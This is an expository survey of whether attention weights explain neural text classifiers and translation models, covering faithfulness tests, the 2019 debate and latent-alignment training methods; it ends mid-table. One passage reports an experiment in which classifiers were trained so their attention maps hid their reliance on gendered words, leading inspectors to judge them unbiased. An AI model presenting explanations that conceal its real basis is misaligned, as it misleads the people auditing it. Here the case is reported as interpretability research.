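# Training methods and architectures meant to make attention a better explanation

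## Attention weights as explanations, and the tests applied to them

Attention is a component of neural networks that combines many vectors into one by taking a weighted average. A model that reads text usually has one vector per word. The weights are non-negative and sum to one, and the network computes new ones for every input. Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio introduced the mechanism for machine translation in 2014 and also plotted the weights. Bastings and Filippova recall in *The elephant in the interpretability room* (2020) that these plots often paired a translated word with its source word.

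Attention heatmaps became a common way to explain a model's decisions. They shade each word of the input by its attention weight, so if *waste* is the darkest word in a film review that the model calls negative, a reader may conclude that *waste* caused the prediction. Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, took such a review and found a second set of weights, centred on the word *was*, that gave the same prediction. Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, used a different method and were similarly sceptical. Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, replied that Jain and Wallace's experiments did not prove that attention is not explanation. *Enhancing Game Review Sentiment Classification on Steam Platform with Attention-Based BiLSTM* (2026) still presents the attention layer it adds to a sentiment classifier as an aid to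 interpretability.

Other researchers treated the 2019 results as a fault to fix, and changed the model so that its attention weights would explain more. The fault had appeared in a handful of tests, most of them on one fairly small architecture.

### The classifier behind most of the experiments

Each word first becomes an embedding, a learned vector that is the same wherever the word occurs. A bidirectional LSTM (BiLSTM) then processes the embeddings. An LSTM (long short-term memory network) is a recurrent network, which processes the text one position at a time and carries a running state along. A BiLSTM makes one pass from each end and joins the two results. Its output at position $t$ is the hidden state $\mathbf{h}_t$. Because both passes carry information along, $\mathbf{h}_t$ can contain information about every word in the text.

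The attention layer scores each hidden state and turns the scores into weights. In the additive form that Bahdanau and his co-authors devised,

$$e_t = \mathbf{v}^\top \tanh(W_h \mathbf{h}_t + W_q \mathbf{q}), \qquad \alpha_t = \frac{\exp e_t}{\sum_k \exp e_k}.$$

Here $\mathbf{v}$, $W_h$ and $W_q$ are learned parameters, and $\mathbf{q}$ is a query, such as the encoded question in question answering. A classifier with a single input text has no query, so $\mathbf{q}$ is either another learned parameter or absent. The expression on the right is the softmax function, which makes every weight positive and makes the weights sum to one. Many later models score the states with a scaled dot product instead; Jain and Wallace tried both forms and got comparable results.

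The model then averages the hidden states, $\mathbf{h}_\alpha = \sum_t \alpha_t \mathbf{h}_t$, and passes the average to a linear output layer. For a two-way decision the probability of the positive class is $\hat{y} = \sigma(\boldsymbol{\theta} \cdot \mathbf{h}_\alpha)$, where $\boldsymbol{\theta}$ is a learned vector and $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The number that goes into $\sigma$ is the logit. Since the output layer is linear, the order of averaging and multiplying makes no difference:

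$$\boldsymbol{\theta} \cdot \mathbf{h}_\alpha = \sum_t \alpha_t z_t, \qquad z_t = \boldsymbol{\theta} \cdot \mathbf{h}_t.$$

The quantity $z_t$ is the logit the model would produce if position $t$ had all the attention. The output is a weighted average of these logits, so the attention weights affect it only to the extent that these logits differ. Much of what the tests found follows from this.

### Faithfulness and plausibility

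An explanation's faithfulness is easy to confuse with its plausibility. Faithfulness is how well the explanation reflects what the model used to reach its prediction. Plausibility is how convincing it looks to people, or how closely it matches the words they would have marked themselves.

Suppose a harsh critic called Marsh signs all his reviews, and a sentiment classifier has learned to associate his name with low ratings. Given "A dull waste of an evening. Marsh", it outputs *negative*, almost entirely because of the signature. A heatmap that highlights *dull* and *waste* is plausible but unfaithful. The developer needs the faithful heatmap, which highlights *Marsh*, even though most readers would take it for a bug.

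Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, argue that it can be harmful to confuse plausibility (how convincing an explanation is to people) with faithfulness (how accurately it reflects the model's reasoning). For example, a judge might take a convincing explanation of a recidivism score for the model's actual reasoning. They also hold that people cannot judge faithfulness by looking at an explanation, because anyone who understood the model well enough to do that would not need the explanation. Better decisions by users do not establish faithfulness either. They imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the nicer-looking heatmaps and make better decisions, even though the highlighted words had nothing to do with the predictions.

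Faithfulness therefore has to be tested by experiments on the model, and every experiment rests on some assumption about what a faithful explanation would imply. Jacovi and Goldberg recommend measuring faithfulness by degrees, because any explanation simpler than the model will fail on some input. According to *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a thesis on explanation methods, different measures can give different results across tasks and models, and their validity remains an open problem.

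### Agreement with gradients and with deleting words

Jain and Wallace began by comparing attention with two other ways of scoring words. They trained BiLSTM classifiers on sentiment, news topics, tweets about drug reactions and hospital discharge notes. They also included question answering and natural language inference (deciding whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither).

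For each test input, they recorded the attention weights and the prediction. Holding the attention weights fixed, they then computed the gradient of the output with respect to each input word, which measures how strongly a small change at that word would move the prediction. They also deleted each word in turn, reran the model and measured how far the output moved. Finally, they compared the ranking of words by attention weight with the rankings by gradient and by deletion, using Kendall's $\tau$, a correlation that equals 1 when two lists have the same order and 0 when the orders are unrelated.

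Their measure of movement in the output, here and in the later tests, is total variation distance:

$$\mathrm{TVD}(\hat{y}_1, \hat{y}_2) = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_i |\hat{y}_{1i} - \hat{y}_{2i}|,$$

where $i$ runs over the classes. With two classes it is simply the change in the probability of either one.

Attention agreed only modestly with the gradients. The mean $\tau$ was 0.37 on the IMDB film reviews, and on a task of distinguishing hockey from baseball posts it was 0.08 for one class and 0.13 for the other. Attention's correlations with the deletion scores were about as weak. Gradients and deletion agreed with each other considerably better on nearly every dataset, so the low figures are not solely due to noise in all such rankings.

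The same experiments included a comparison model that kept the attention mechanism but replaced the BiLSTM with an encoder that transforms each word's embedding separately, without mixing information between positions. The correlation between attention weights and gradients rose to about 0.65 on both the film reviews and the hockey and baseball posts, and to 0.81 on a task of distinguishing two kinds of anaemia. The weaker correlation in the original model therefore seems to have come from the BiLSTM encoder.

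Jain and Wallace concede that gradients are not a gold standard. *Is Attention Explanation?*, a survey of the debate by Bibal, Cardon and colleagues, describes a later comparison by Neely and colleagues, who found only slight agreement among several established explanation methods, including attention. Neely's group concluded that agreement between methods should not be used as a criterion at all.

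### Shuffled weights and adversarial weights

In the permutation test, Jain and Wallace ran the trained model once, kept its hidden states, shuffled the attention weights among the positions and fed the new weighted average of the states to the output layer. They repeated the shuffle 100 times per input and took the median change in the output. In many cases the change was small even though a single word had held a large share of the attention. For the review containing *waste*, which the model had given a 0.01 probability of being positive, the median change was 0.006.

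A three-word text shows how this can happen. Suppose two models both assign it attention weights of (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) but differ in their per-position logits. The first model has flat logits, (2.0, 1.9, 2.1), so the weighted average is 1.99 and the probability is 0.880. Swapping the first and third weights changes the average to 2.05 and the probability to 0.886. The second model has uneven logits, (3.0, −0.2, 0.0). Its average and probability are similar at first, 2.06 and 0.887, but the same swap lowers them to 0.26 and 0.565. Both models would produce the same heatmap, with the first word darkest, but the heatmap matters to the output only when the logits are uneven.

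Random shuffles may miss the most damaging alternatives, so Jain and Wallace also searched for them. The adversarial attention test needs a measure of distance between two sets of weights, and they used Jensen-Shannon divergence:

$$\mathrm{JSD}(\alpha, \alpha') = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathrm{KL}[\alpha \,\|\, \bar{\alpha}] + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathrm{KL}[\alpha' \,\|\, \bar{\alpha}], \qquad \bar{\alpha} = \tfrac{1}{2}(\alpha + \alpha').$$

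KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, $\mathrm{KL}[p \,\|\, q] = \sum_t p_t \ln (p_t / q_t)$. The result is 0 when the weights are identical and at its maximum, $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$, when no position has weight in both sets.

For each input, an optimiser searches for attention weights as far as possible from the originals without changing the output by more than a tolerance $\epsilon$, which is 0.01 for classification and 0.05 for question answering. It searches for several sets of weights at once and favours sets that differ from one another. The input's score is the largest divergence from the original weights among the sets that stayed within the tolerance.

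On many inputs the score came close to 0.69. The three-word example again shows why. With flat logits, the weights (0, 0.1, 0.9) produce an output of 0.889, which is within tolerance of the original 0.880, and the divergence is 0.44. With uneven logits, any weights that keep the output that close must leave between 0.65 and 0.74 of the attention on the first word, so the adversary has very little freedom to change them.

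The one consistent exception was discharge notes that the model classified as showing diabetes, where shuffling the weights changed the output a great deal and the search found no distant alternatives. Jain and Wallace attributed this to a few words that almost determine the diagnosis by themselves. They also acknowledged that the adversarial result could mislead, because a prediction may have several good explanations and because the attention layer might never have produced the weights that the search found.

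### Erasing hidden states

Serrano and Smith asked only whether attention weights rank the importance of the hidden states they multiply, which is a weaker requirement than identifying important words. Their erasure test sets some of the weights to zero, rescales the rest to sum to one, and runs the output layer again. The rescaling keeps the weighted average of the hidden states from shrinking towards zero, a range the output layer was not trained on.

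They used four datasets with five or ten classes each. The classes were topics for the Yahoo questions and ratings for the IMDB, Amazon and Yelp reviews. Some models had a single attention layer over all the words. Others were hierarchical, with attention over the words of each sentence and then over the sentences.

Erasing only the most heavily weighted state usually changed the output more than erasing a random one, which counts in favour of attention, but often neither had much effect. Even when the two states' weights differed by 0.4, many of the differences in effect were close to zero. In the hierarchical models with recurrent encoders, neither erasure changed the predicted class in 84 to 90 per cent of test inputs, depending on the dataset. These models typically take a weighted average over ten sentences or fewer, so one would expect erasing the most heavily weighted sentence to have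 more effect.

The fuller version of the test erases states from the top of the ranking downwards until the predicted class changes. A good ranking should change it after few erasures. Serrano and Smith compared attention with a random order, with an order given by the gradient of the decision with respect to each attention weight, and with the product of gradient and weight. Attention often beat the random order but did clearly worse than the gradients. For every model with an encoder, the inputs on which the gradient order needed fewer erasures outnumbered those on which attention did by at least 1.6 to 1. In the single-layer recurrent models, the decision often stayed the same until most of the states had been erased, even though the most highly weighted ones were erased first.

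In the three-word example, erasing the first word alone changes the uneven model's prediction. The weights become (0, 0.67, 0.33), and the probability falls to 0.467. The flat model's prediction stays the same no matter which states are erased, as long as one remains, because each of its per-position logits is positive.

The encoder also made a large difference here. When Serrano and Smith replaced the recurrent encoder with a convolutional one, which mixes each word only with close neighbours, decisions in the single-layer models flipped much sooner. With no encoder, they flipped even sooner, and attention ranked the states about as well as gradients did, or better. Serrano and Smith attribute this to recurrent encoders spreading the signal from a few informative words over many hidden states. However, removing the encoder lowered the single-layer models' accuracy by three to six points.

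### A trained adversary and a diagnostic with frozen weights

Wiegreffe and Pinter's reply starts with how Jain and Wallace obtained their adversarial weights. A trained model computes its attention with parameters learned jointly with the rest of the model. The adversarial search detaches the weights from those parameters and treats each input as a separate problem. An average IMDB review has 179 words, so the search can adjust 179 weights and has only one output to preserve, which makes its success not very surprising. They also argue that a second explanation does not refute the first, because attention scores offer *an* explanation of the prediction, not necessarily the only one.

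They proposed four checks of their own. The simplest is to train the same model with all attention weights fixed at equal values. If it does as well, the task doesn't need attention and is a poor test of whether attention explains anything. On two news-topic datasets, the model's F1 scores, which combine precision and recall, were 0.964 and 0.942 with learned attention and 0.960 and 0.934 with equal weights, and they dropped both datasets from the later experiments. On the diabetes notes the gap was substantial, 0.775 with learned attention against 0.706 with equal weights.

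They also retrained the ordinary model from eight random starting points to see how much attention varies by chance. The weights varied little on the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, a collection of single sentences from film reviews. They varied widely on discharge notes for patients without diabetes, so it is less impressive that adversarial weights far from the originals were found for those notes.

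Their third check trains an actual adversary, a complete model with one set of parameters for all inputs. For each input the training loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathrm{TVD}(\hat{y}_a, \hat{y}_b) - \lambda\, \mathrm{KL}(\alpha_a \,\|\, \alpha_b),$$

where $b$ marks the ordinary model, $a$ marks the adversary, and $\lambda$ sets how much the adversary gains by moving its attention away. This is much harder than rearranging weights one input at a time, and still it partly worked. On IMDB the adversary reached an average divergence of 0.405 while its predictions moved by only 0.014 on average and its F1 score held up. On the sentiment sentences the divergence reached 0.514. The adversaries were less extreme than those of Jain and Wallace, and Wiegreffe and Pinter accept that their existence should worry anyone who wants a single faithful reading from attention.

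The remaining test, the diagnostic with frozen weights, provides the best evidence on the other side. It uses a multi-layer perceptron, a small network that processes each word separately, without context. The experimenter supplies the weights for averaging its outputs and keeps them fixed through training and testing. If weights taken from an LSTM help this network, they must carry some information about individual words. The F1 scores for weights from four sources were as follows.

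| Origin of the weights | Diabetes | Anaemia | Sentiment sentences | IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Learned by the small network itself | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| Ordinary LSTM | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| Trained adversary | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The LSTM's weights did better than those the small network learned for itself on every dataset, though only narrowly on the sentiment sentences. The adversary's weights mostly worked poorly, and did worse than equal weights on two of the four datasets. Anaemia is the exception, which Wiegreffe and Pinter attribute to its many positive cases, each with a handful of telltale words. So ordinary attention picks out words that are useful for the task. This is a weaker property than faithfulness, since the LSTM itself may have relied on other words, or on the same words through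 other positions.

The two papers disagree less than their titles suggest. Jacovi and Goldberg trace the dispute to different assumptions. Jain and Wallace look at individual decisions and expect similar ones to have similar explanations. Wiegreffe and Pinter compare whole models and fault an explanation method if it gives different explanations for two models that make the same predictions. The BiLSTM's attention was imperfect by both standards, to a degree that varied by dataset.

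### Sufficiency and comprehensiveness

The interventions on attention weights described so far all take place after the encoder has run. *ERASER* (DeYoung, Jain and colleagues, 2019) intervenes on the input text instead. It is a benchmark of seven datasets in which people have marked the words or sentences that support each label, called rationales. It scores an explanation by how well it matches these human rationales and by how much the text it selects affects the model's prediction.

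Let $m(x)_j$ be the probability that the model gives to its predicted class $j$ on input $x$, and let $r$ be the set of words that the explanation highlights. Then

$$\text{comprehensiveness} = m(x)_j - m(x \setminus r)_j, \qquad \text{sufficiency} = m(x)_j - m(r)_j.$$

Comprehensiveness is the drop in the probability of the model's prediction when the highlighted words are removed, so a high value is good. Sufficiency is the drop when only the highlighted words remain, so a low value is good. Attention scores every word without selecting a set, so DeYoung and colleagues averaged each measure over the top 1, 5, 10, 20 and 50 per cent of words.

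On most datasets their model was BERT, a pretrained transformer, with a BiLSTM and additive attention on top. They ranked words by attention, by gradients, at random, and by LIME, a method that perturbs an input many times and fits a simple model to the resulting predictions. These are the comprehensiveness scores on the five datasets where the model used BERT:

| Dataset | Attention | Gradients | LIME | Random |
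|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 0.129 | 0.142 | 0.187 | 0.058 |
| FEVER (checking claims) | 0.037 | 0.059 | 0.212 | 0.034 |
| MultiRC (reading comprehension) | 0.036 | 0.077 | 0.213 | 0.029 |
| CoS-E (commonsense questions) | 0.080 | 0.124 | 0.223 | 0.072 |
| e-SNLI (inference) | 0.105 | 0.180 | 0.437 | 0.081 |

Attention ranked last among the three non-random methods every time, and on FEVER it scored almost the same as the random baseline. It did better on some of the sufficiency tests, where lower scores are better. On film reviews it scored 0.097, close to LIME's 0.093 and far better than the random baseline's 0.330, but on e-SNLI it did worse than random.

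The order tended to reverse when the methods were compared with human rationales, and DeYoung and colleagues took this as a sign that attention is more plausible than faithful. Their figures support this unevenly. Attention had a large lead only on the two datasets with the longest documents, where the model used older word vectors instead of BERT and classified poorly. On FEVER and e-SNLI, LIME matched the human rationales better than attention did.

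### Human judgement

Bibal and colleagues describe several studies that compare attention with people's judgments or reading behavior. Vashishth and colleagues asked judges whether the three most heavily weighted words in each of 200 samples were relevant to the model's prediction. The judges agreed very closely with one another (Cohen's $\kappa$, which corrects for chance agreement, was above 0.8). Sen and colleagues had people highlight the important words in a text and found that attention over a bidirectional recurrent network matched the highlights fairly well, especially for words on which the annotators agreed. Sood and colleagues compared attention with eye-tracking records of people answering questions about a text and found a closer match on easier tasks.

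These are measurements of plausibility, which can differ greatly from faithfulness, as an experiment by Pruthi and colleagues showed in 2020. They built datasets in which gendered words such as pronouns predicted the label, and trained classifiers with a penalty for placing attention on those words. According to Bibal and colleagues, the classifiers kept using the gendered words, but the attention maps no longer showed them, and people who inspected the maps concluded that the models were unbiased.

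### Two diagnoses

Most attempts at repair start from one of two explanations for these results. One is that attention ranks hidden states, but the heatmap shows that ranking over words. In a recurrent encoder, the state at *waste* may contain information about *boring* six words earlier, and the state at *was* may contain information about both. Jain and Wallace suspected this from the start, and the encoder comparisons support them: correlations rose and decisions flipped sooner when each state had less access to the rest of the text. Bastings and Filippova argue for the same reason that explanations should use saliency methods such as gradients instead of attention, since these methods usually trace the computation back to the input words.

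The other diagnosis concerns training. The task loss depends on the attention weights only through the prediction, so it contains no term that rewards informative weights. The algebra of the linear output layer makes this precise. Write $\bar{z} = \sum_k \alpha_k z_k$ for the model's logit and hold the hidden states fixed. Then

$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial e_t} = \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial \bar{z}}\; \alpha_t \,(z_t - \bar{z}).$$

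The gradient on an attention score is proportional to the gap between that position's logit and the average. For the first word of the three-word text, the factor $\alpha_t (z_t - \bar{z})$ is 0.658 with uneven logits and 0.007 with flat ones. Once the encoder has copied the evidence into every hidden state, training barely favors one set of weights over another. The small gap between learned and equal weights on the news datasets is what one would expect in that case.

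This does not make uninformative weights inevitable. *Attention with Trained Embeddings Provably Selects Important Tokens* (2025) analyses a one-layer attention classifier with a linear output, trained only with the ordinary logistic loss, and claims that its attention provably selects the important tokens. The model's embeddings go straight into the attention layer, with no recurrent encoder to spread evidence across tokens.

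## Replacing attention with a latent alignment variable

Long before attention existed, statistical machine translation modeled which source word produces which target word. The IBM models, which Brown and colleagues published in 1993, represent this link as a latent alignment, an unobserved random variable whose value is a position in the source sentence. Attention weights have the form of probabilities for this variable. But ordinary soft attention averages the hidden states and never selects a position, so no step of the computation corresponds to a target word coming from one particular source position.

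Deng, Kim and colleagues (2018), in *Latent Alignment and Variational Attention*, tried to close this gap. They kept the network that computes the weights but changed what the weights multiply, so that each weight is the probability of an event in the model. They wanted better predictions and a sounder way to analyse alignments, and left using the alignments for interpretability to future work. The paper appeared a year before the 2019 tests of attention, so they did not design the method to pass them.

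### Averaging states or averaging predictions

Let $x$ stand for the hidden states of the $T$ source words. The alignment $z$ is a vector with a 1 at the selected position and 0 everywhere else (it has nothing to do with the per-position logits $z_t$ used earlier). The model computes the probability of each position with the usual softmax, so $p(z_i = 1) = \alpha_i$. In translation the query is a summary of the target words produced so far. Write $f(x, z)$ for the probability that the output layer gives to the correct next word when it receives only the state that $z$ selects. Three training objectives are then possible:

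$$\begin{aligned}
\text{marginal likelihood:} \quad & \log \mathbb{E}_z[f(x,z)] \\
\text{soft attention:} \quad & \log f(x, \mathbb{E}_z[z]) \\
\text{hard attention:} \quad & \mathbb{E}_z[\log f(x,z)]
\end{aligned}$$

The formulas differ only in where they average. Suppose two source positions have weights 0.6 and 0.4, and the output layer would give the correct word a probability of 0.9 from the first state alone and 0.1 from the second state alone.

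The marginal likelihood averages the two predictions, giving $0.6 \times 0.9 + 0.4 \times 0.1 = 0.58$. Soft attention averages before predicting, since $\mathbb{E}_z[z]$ is the vector of attention weights. If the output is a two-way choice from a linear layer, the logits for the two states are 2.20 and −2.20, their weighted average is 0.44, and the probability is about 0.61. Hard attention averages the logarithms of the two predictions, which gives −0.98, the logarithm of about 0.37. The logarithm is concave, so by Jensen's inequality this average never exceeds the logarithm of the marginal likelihood, and hard attention therefore maximises a lower bound on it.

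Soft attention can approximate the marginal probability well, although it is neither an upper nor a lower bound on it. Deng and colleagues prove that the soft attention probability differs from the marginal probability by at most $c$, where $c$ bounds the curvature of $f$ as the weights vary. The two are equal when one position has all the weight.

The marginal likelihood is useful for explanation because it is a sum with one term per position. In the example, the first position contributes 0.54 of the 0.58 and the second contributes 0.04. Under soft attention, the logit can be divided in a similar way if the output layer is linear. But translation models usually apply a non-linear network after the average, so their output doesn't divide into one share per position.

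### The prior and the posterior

The weights 0.6 and 0.4 are a prior: the model computes them before it knows the output word and uses them to predict it. Once the word is known, Bayes' rule gives a second distribution,

$$p(z_i = 1 \mid y) = \frac{\alpha_i\, f(x, i)}{\sum_k \alpha_k\, f(x, k)},$$

where $f(x,i)$ is the prediction from state $i$ alone and $y$ is the output word. In the example, the posterior probability of the first position is 0.54/0.58, or 0.93. The model was only moderately inclined towards the first position in advance, but given that the word did appear, the first position almost certainly generated it.

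A heatmap could show either the prior or the posterior. The prior shows how the model distributed probability over possible alignments when it made the prediction. The posterior shows how much each alignment contributed to the probability of a particular word, and the model does not use it to produce that word. The analyst also has to choose a word that suits the question. If the word comes from the reference translation, the posterior describes how the model would account for a word it might never have chosen.

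The posterior also governs how the attention scores learn. Writing $e_i$ for the score of position $i$ before the softmax and differentiating the log marginal likelihood gives

$$\frac{\partial \log p(y)}{\partial e_i} = p(z_i = 1 \mid y) - \alpha_i .$$

Training raises the score of any position whose posterior exceeds its prior, as it does by 0.33 for the first position in the example. This seems to answer the complaint that ordinary training has no term for informative weights, but the method has the same weakness when every hidden state predicts the word equally well. The posterior then equals the prior, the gradient is zero, and the weights can stay where they are.

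### Training with a lower bound

The exact marginal likelihood is expensive. The model has to run its output layer, with a softmax over the whole vocabulary, once for each source position instead of once per target word. Deng and colleagues therefore developed variational attention, which trains on the evidence lower bound (ELBO):

$$\log \mathbb{E}_z[f(x,z)] \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}_{z \sim q}[\log f(x,z)] - \mathrm{KL}[\,q(z)\,\|\,p(z)\,].$$

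Here $q$ is any distribution over positions, and the bound is exact when $q$ equals the posterior. In the example, $q = (0.8, 0.2)$ gives a bound of −0.64, which corresponds to a probability of 0.53. Setting $q$ to the posterior, (0.93, 0.07), gives the exact probability of 0.58. Setting $q$ to the prior makes the KL term zero and recovers hard attention, which gives 0.37.

This also explains why a model with hard attention learns to commit to a single position even when it has little basis for choosing. Its bound falls short by the KL divergence from the prior to the posterior, which is 0.44 in the example. Most of that comes from the 40 per cent of weight on a position that predicts badly. The objective heavily penalises any weight on such a position, which pushes the model to concentrate its weight.

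A second neural network, the inference network, computes $q$. In translation, it runs one bidirectional LSTM over the source sentence and another over the complete target sentence, then scores each pair of positions. Unlike the attention layer, it therefore has access to the target word whose alignment it is estimating. The KL term pulls the prior towards $q$, so the ordinary attention weights are also trained on this information. At test time, the translation model runs without the inference network.

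To avoid visiting every position during training, the method draws a single $z$ from $q$ and runs the output layer on that state. The gradient for the inference network's parameters $\phi$ then comes from REINFORCE, a standard estimator for random choices:

$$\left(\log f(x,z) - B\right)\nabla_\phi \log q(z), \qquad B = \log f(x, \mathbb{E}_{z' \sim p}[z']).$$

$B$ is a baseline that reduces the noise of the estimate. A log probability is never positive, so without a baseline every sampled position would lose probability, though good positions would lose less than bad ones. The baseline here is the soft-attention prediction, so a sampled position gains probability only if it predicts the output better than soft attention does. In the example, $B$ is $\log 0.61$. Drawing the first position gives a factor of +0.39 and raises its probability under $q$, while drawing the second gives −1.81 and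 lowers it. The KL term needs no sampling because the model can compute its gradient directly.

Deng and colleagues also tried a relaxed variant in which $z$ is a mixture of positions drawn from a Dirichlet distribution, a distribution over sets of non-negative weights that sum to one. As in soft attention, several positions can contribute to one word, but the mixture is random. The exact expectation is intractable, so the method has to sample. From a random start, training converged to uniform Dirichlet parameters, so Deng and colleagues first trained the model on the hard-attention type of bound before introducing the inference network.

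### Results on translation and image questions

The main experiment used IWSLT 2014 German-English, a small translation dataset. BLEU scores a translation by its overlap with a reference translation. Perplexity measures how poorly the model predicts the reference words, so lower is better. Entropy measures how widely the prior spreads over the source positions.

| Training objective | BLEU | Perplexity | Entropy of the prior |
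|---|---|---|---|
| Soft attention | 32.77 | 7.17 | 1.24 |
| Exact marginal likelihood | 33.29 | 6.34 | 0.82 |
| Hard attention, all positions enumerated | 31.40 | 7.37 | 0.05 |
| Variational attention, all positions enumerated | 33.68 | 6.08 | 0.54 |
| Variational attention, one sample | 33.30 | 6.17 | 0.52 |
| Variational attention, Dirichlet | 30.05 | 7.58 | 2.02 |

Hard attention did worse than soft attention even when Deng and colleagues removed the sampling noise by enumerating every position, so the problem is its bound. The variational version also optimises a bound, yet it slightly outperformed the exact objective. They suspect the inference network gives the prior a better training signal. The Dirichlet variant had the worst BLEU and perplexity, and its attention was more diffuse than any other model's. They attributed this to the difficulty of reaching concentrated distributions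 under the Dirichlet KL term, and two alternative distributions did not solve the problem.

Low values in the entropy column show that a model puts most of its weight on a few positions, which makes its heatmap cleaner, but not that the heatmap is a better explanation. Hard attention has by far the cleanest heatmaps and translates worse than soft attention.

On the larger WMT 2017 English-German task, variational attention raised BLEU from 24.10 to 24.98. Results were less consistent on visual question answering, where the model attends to image regions to answer a question. Training with the exact marginal likelihood improved both the negative log-likelihood (1.69 against 1.76 for soft attention; lower is better) and the task's accuracy measure (60.33 against 58.93). Variational attention with enumeration matched that likelihood, but its accuracy was 58.44, below soft attention. With single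 samples, its accuracy was 57.52.

The marginal objective can improve the likelihood without improving the alignments, because it mixes several softmax distributions, and such a mixture can represent output distributions that a single softmax cannot. *Surprisingly Easy Hard-Attention for Sequence to Sequence Learning* (Shankar, Garg and Sarawagi, 2018) addressed this possibility. Its method, beam-joint attention, sums over only the $K$ positions with the highest weights and needs neither sampling nor an inference network. With $K = 6$, it raised BLEU by 0.8 to 1.7 points over soft attention on five translation tasks and increased training time by 20 to 30 per cent.

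They then took models trained with six positions and translated using only the top one, which removes the mixture. BLEU on German-English fell from 29.0 to 28.4, still above the 27.7 of soft attention. Scores on the other two language pairs also stayed above soft attention, so the mixture explains at most part of the gain. The experiment is also close to a sufficiency test on hidden states, since the single most heavily weighted state preserved most of the translation quality. It is less demanding than a test on individual predictions, because BLEU can stay the same while many of the words change. In the models of Deng and colleagues, good perplexity required more than one position, but using more than five helped little.

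### Exact sums for short strings

Enumerating positions is feasible when the output vocabulary is an alphabet. In *Hard Non-Monotonic Attention for Character-Level Transduction*, Wu, Shapiro and Cotterell (2018) applied the exact marginal likelihood to three such tasks: converting spelling to pronunciation, transliterating names and inflecting words.

At first sight the sum covers far too many alignments. Each output character may come from any input character, so an input of length $|x|$ and an output of length $|y|$ have $|x|^{|y|}$ alignments. One of their examples is the Pingelapese verb *mejr*, whose gerund is *mejmejr*. Four input letters and seven output letters allow 16,384 alignments. But if each alignment choice depends only on the input and the characters already produced, and not on earlier alignment choices, the sum over whole alignments factorises:

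$$p(y \mid x) = \prod_{i=1}^{|y|} \sum_{j=1}^{|x|} \alpha_j(i)\; p(y_i \mid a_i = j,\, y_{<i},\, x),$$

where $a_i = j$ means that output character $i$ aligns to input character $j$, and $\alpha_j(i)$ is the probability of that link. The 16,384 terms shrink to seven sums of four. Wu and colleagues point out that this is IBM Model 1 with two additions, a learned prior over positions and a dependence on the characters already produced. Their larger models gave these results, averaged over datasets and languages:

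| Training | Pronunciation, words wrong (%) | Transliteration, words right (%) | Inflection, words right (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soft attention | 28.6 | 40.5 | 92.2 |
| Hard attention, exact sum | 28.2 | 41.1 | 93.6 |
| Hard attention, sampled with REINFORCE | 29.7 | 36.9 | 92.8 |

All three rows use the same architecture and the same number of parameters. The exact sum beat soft attention on every task, though with smaller models soft attention was slightly better on transliteration. Sampling did worse than the exact sum everywhere, which suggests that much of hard attention's poor reputation comes from how people trained it.

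The evidence about the alignments themselves is weaker. Wu and colleagues plot one Finnish word under both models and judge the latent alignment "more interpretable", with a clear boundary at the prefixes. They also count crossing alignments in the pronunciation task, where letters and sounds almost always follow the same order. On the larger dataset, 320 of 113,438 words had crossing links under soft attention and 103 under the exact model. This is an improvement, but both models preserved the order in more than 99 per cent of the words.

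Wu and Cotterell (2019), in *Exact Hard Monotonic Attention for Character-Level Transduction*, built that regularity into the model by allowing the alignment only to stay in place or move forward. Each choice depends on the previous one, so the simple factorisation no longer holds. The forward algorithm for hidden Markov models still computes the exact sum, but increases the computation by a further factor of $|x|$. Accuracy on inflection rose from 92.9 per cent with soft attention to 93.8 with the unconstrained latent alignment and 94.4 with the monotonic one. Earlier monotonic systems had done worse than unconstrained ones. Wu and Cotterell attribute this to taking alignments from a separate program, whose mistakes the main model could not correct.

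Later, *Equivariant Transduction through Invariant Alignment* (White and Cotterell, 2022) used the separation between aligning and translating to enforce a property of the alignment. They worked on SCAN, an artificial task in which a model turns commands such as *jump twice* into sequences of actions. Their aligner gives the same alignment when one verb replaces another, and only the translating component responds to the change. A reader knows this property from the network's design, without having to infer it from a heatmap. The model outperformed an earlier network based on the same kind of symmetry on all the splits they tested.

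### Word alignment as evidence

In translation, unlike in sentiment classification, bilingual annotators can mark which source word each target word translates, and researchers can compare these links with the model's. The usual measure is the alignment error rate, which is zero for perfect agreement and rises with both missing and extra links. If the annotators mark every link as certain, it equals one minus the F1 score.

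Deng and colleagues instead inspected plots of the alignments. The prior of variational attention closely resembles soft attention but is sharper. Both align the inserted English word *orientation* to a comma, because the German source has no equivalent. The inference network's alignments look better where word order differs between the languages, and it correctly links *turning* to *verwandelt*. But the inference network is a separate network that estimates the posterior. The model does not use this estimate when translating, and the estimate may differ from the posterior that Bayes' rule would give.

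In *Posterior Attention Models for Sequence to Sequence Learning*, Shankar and Sarawagi (2019) used the posterior in translation itself. After the model produces a word, it updates its attention based on that word and passes the posterior to the next decoding step, where soft attention would pass on the prior. They report better BLEU and alignment accuracy than existing attention mechanisms on five translation and two inflection tasks. The posterior influences later words, though it still plays no part in choosing the word it explains.

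Their model was a recurrent network with a single attention head. Chatterjee, Sarawagi and Jyothi (2022), in *Accurate Online Posterior Alignments for Principled Lexically-Constrained Decoding*, moved the idea to the Transformer, the architecture behind most current language models, which computes many sets of attention weights in parallel heads and successive layers. They added a small module that receives the output word along with the decoder's state and computes an alignment from both. They tested it on ten translation directions, forcing the model to produce the reference translation so that its links would be comparable with the annotators'. Four of the directions show the pattern in alignment error rates, in per cent:

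| Source of the alignment | German to English | English to French | English to Hindi | Japanese to English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary attention, at the step that produces the word | 32.4 | 24.0 | 49.1 | 62.2 |
| Ordinary attention, one step later | 20.0 | 14.7 | 35.3 | 53.6 |
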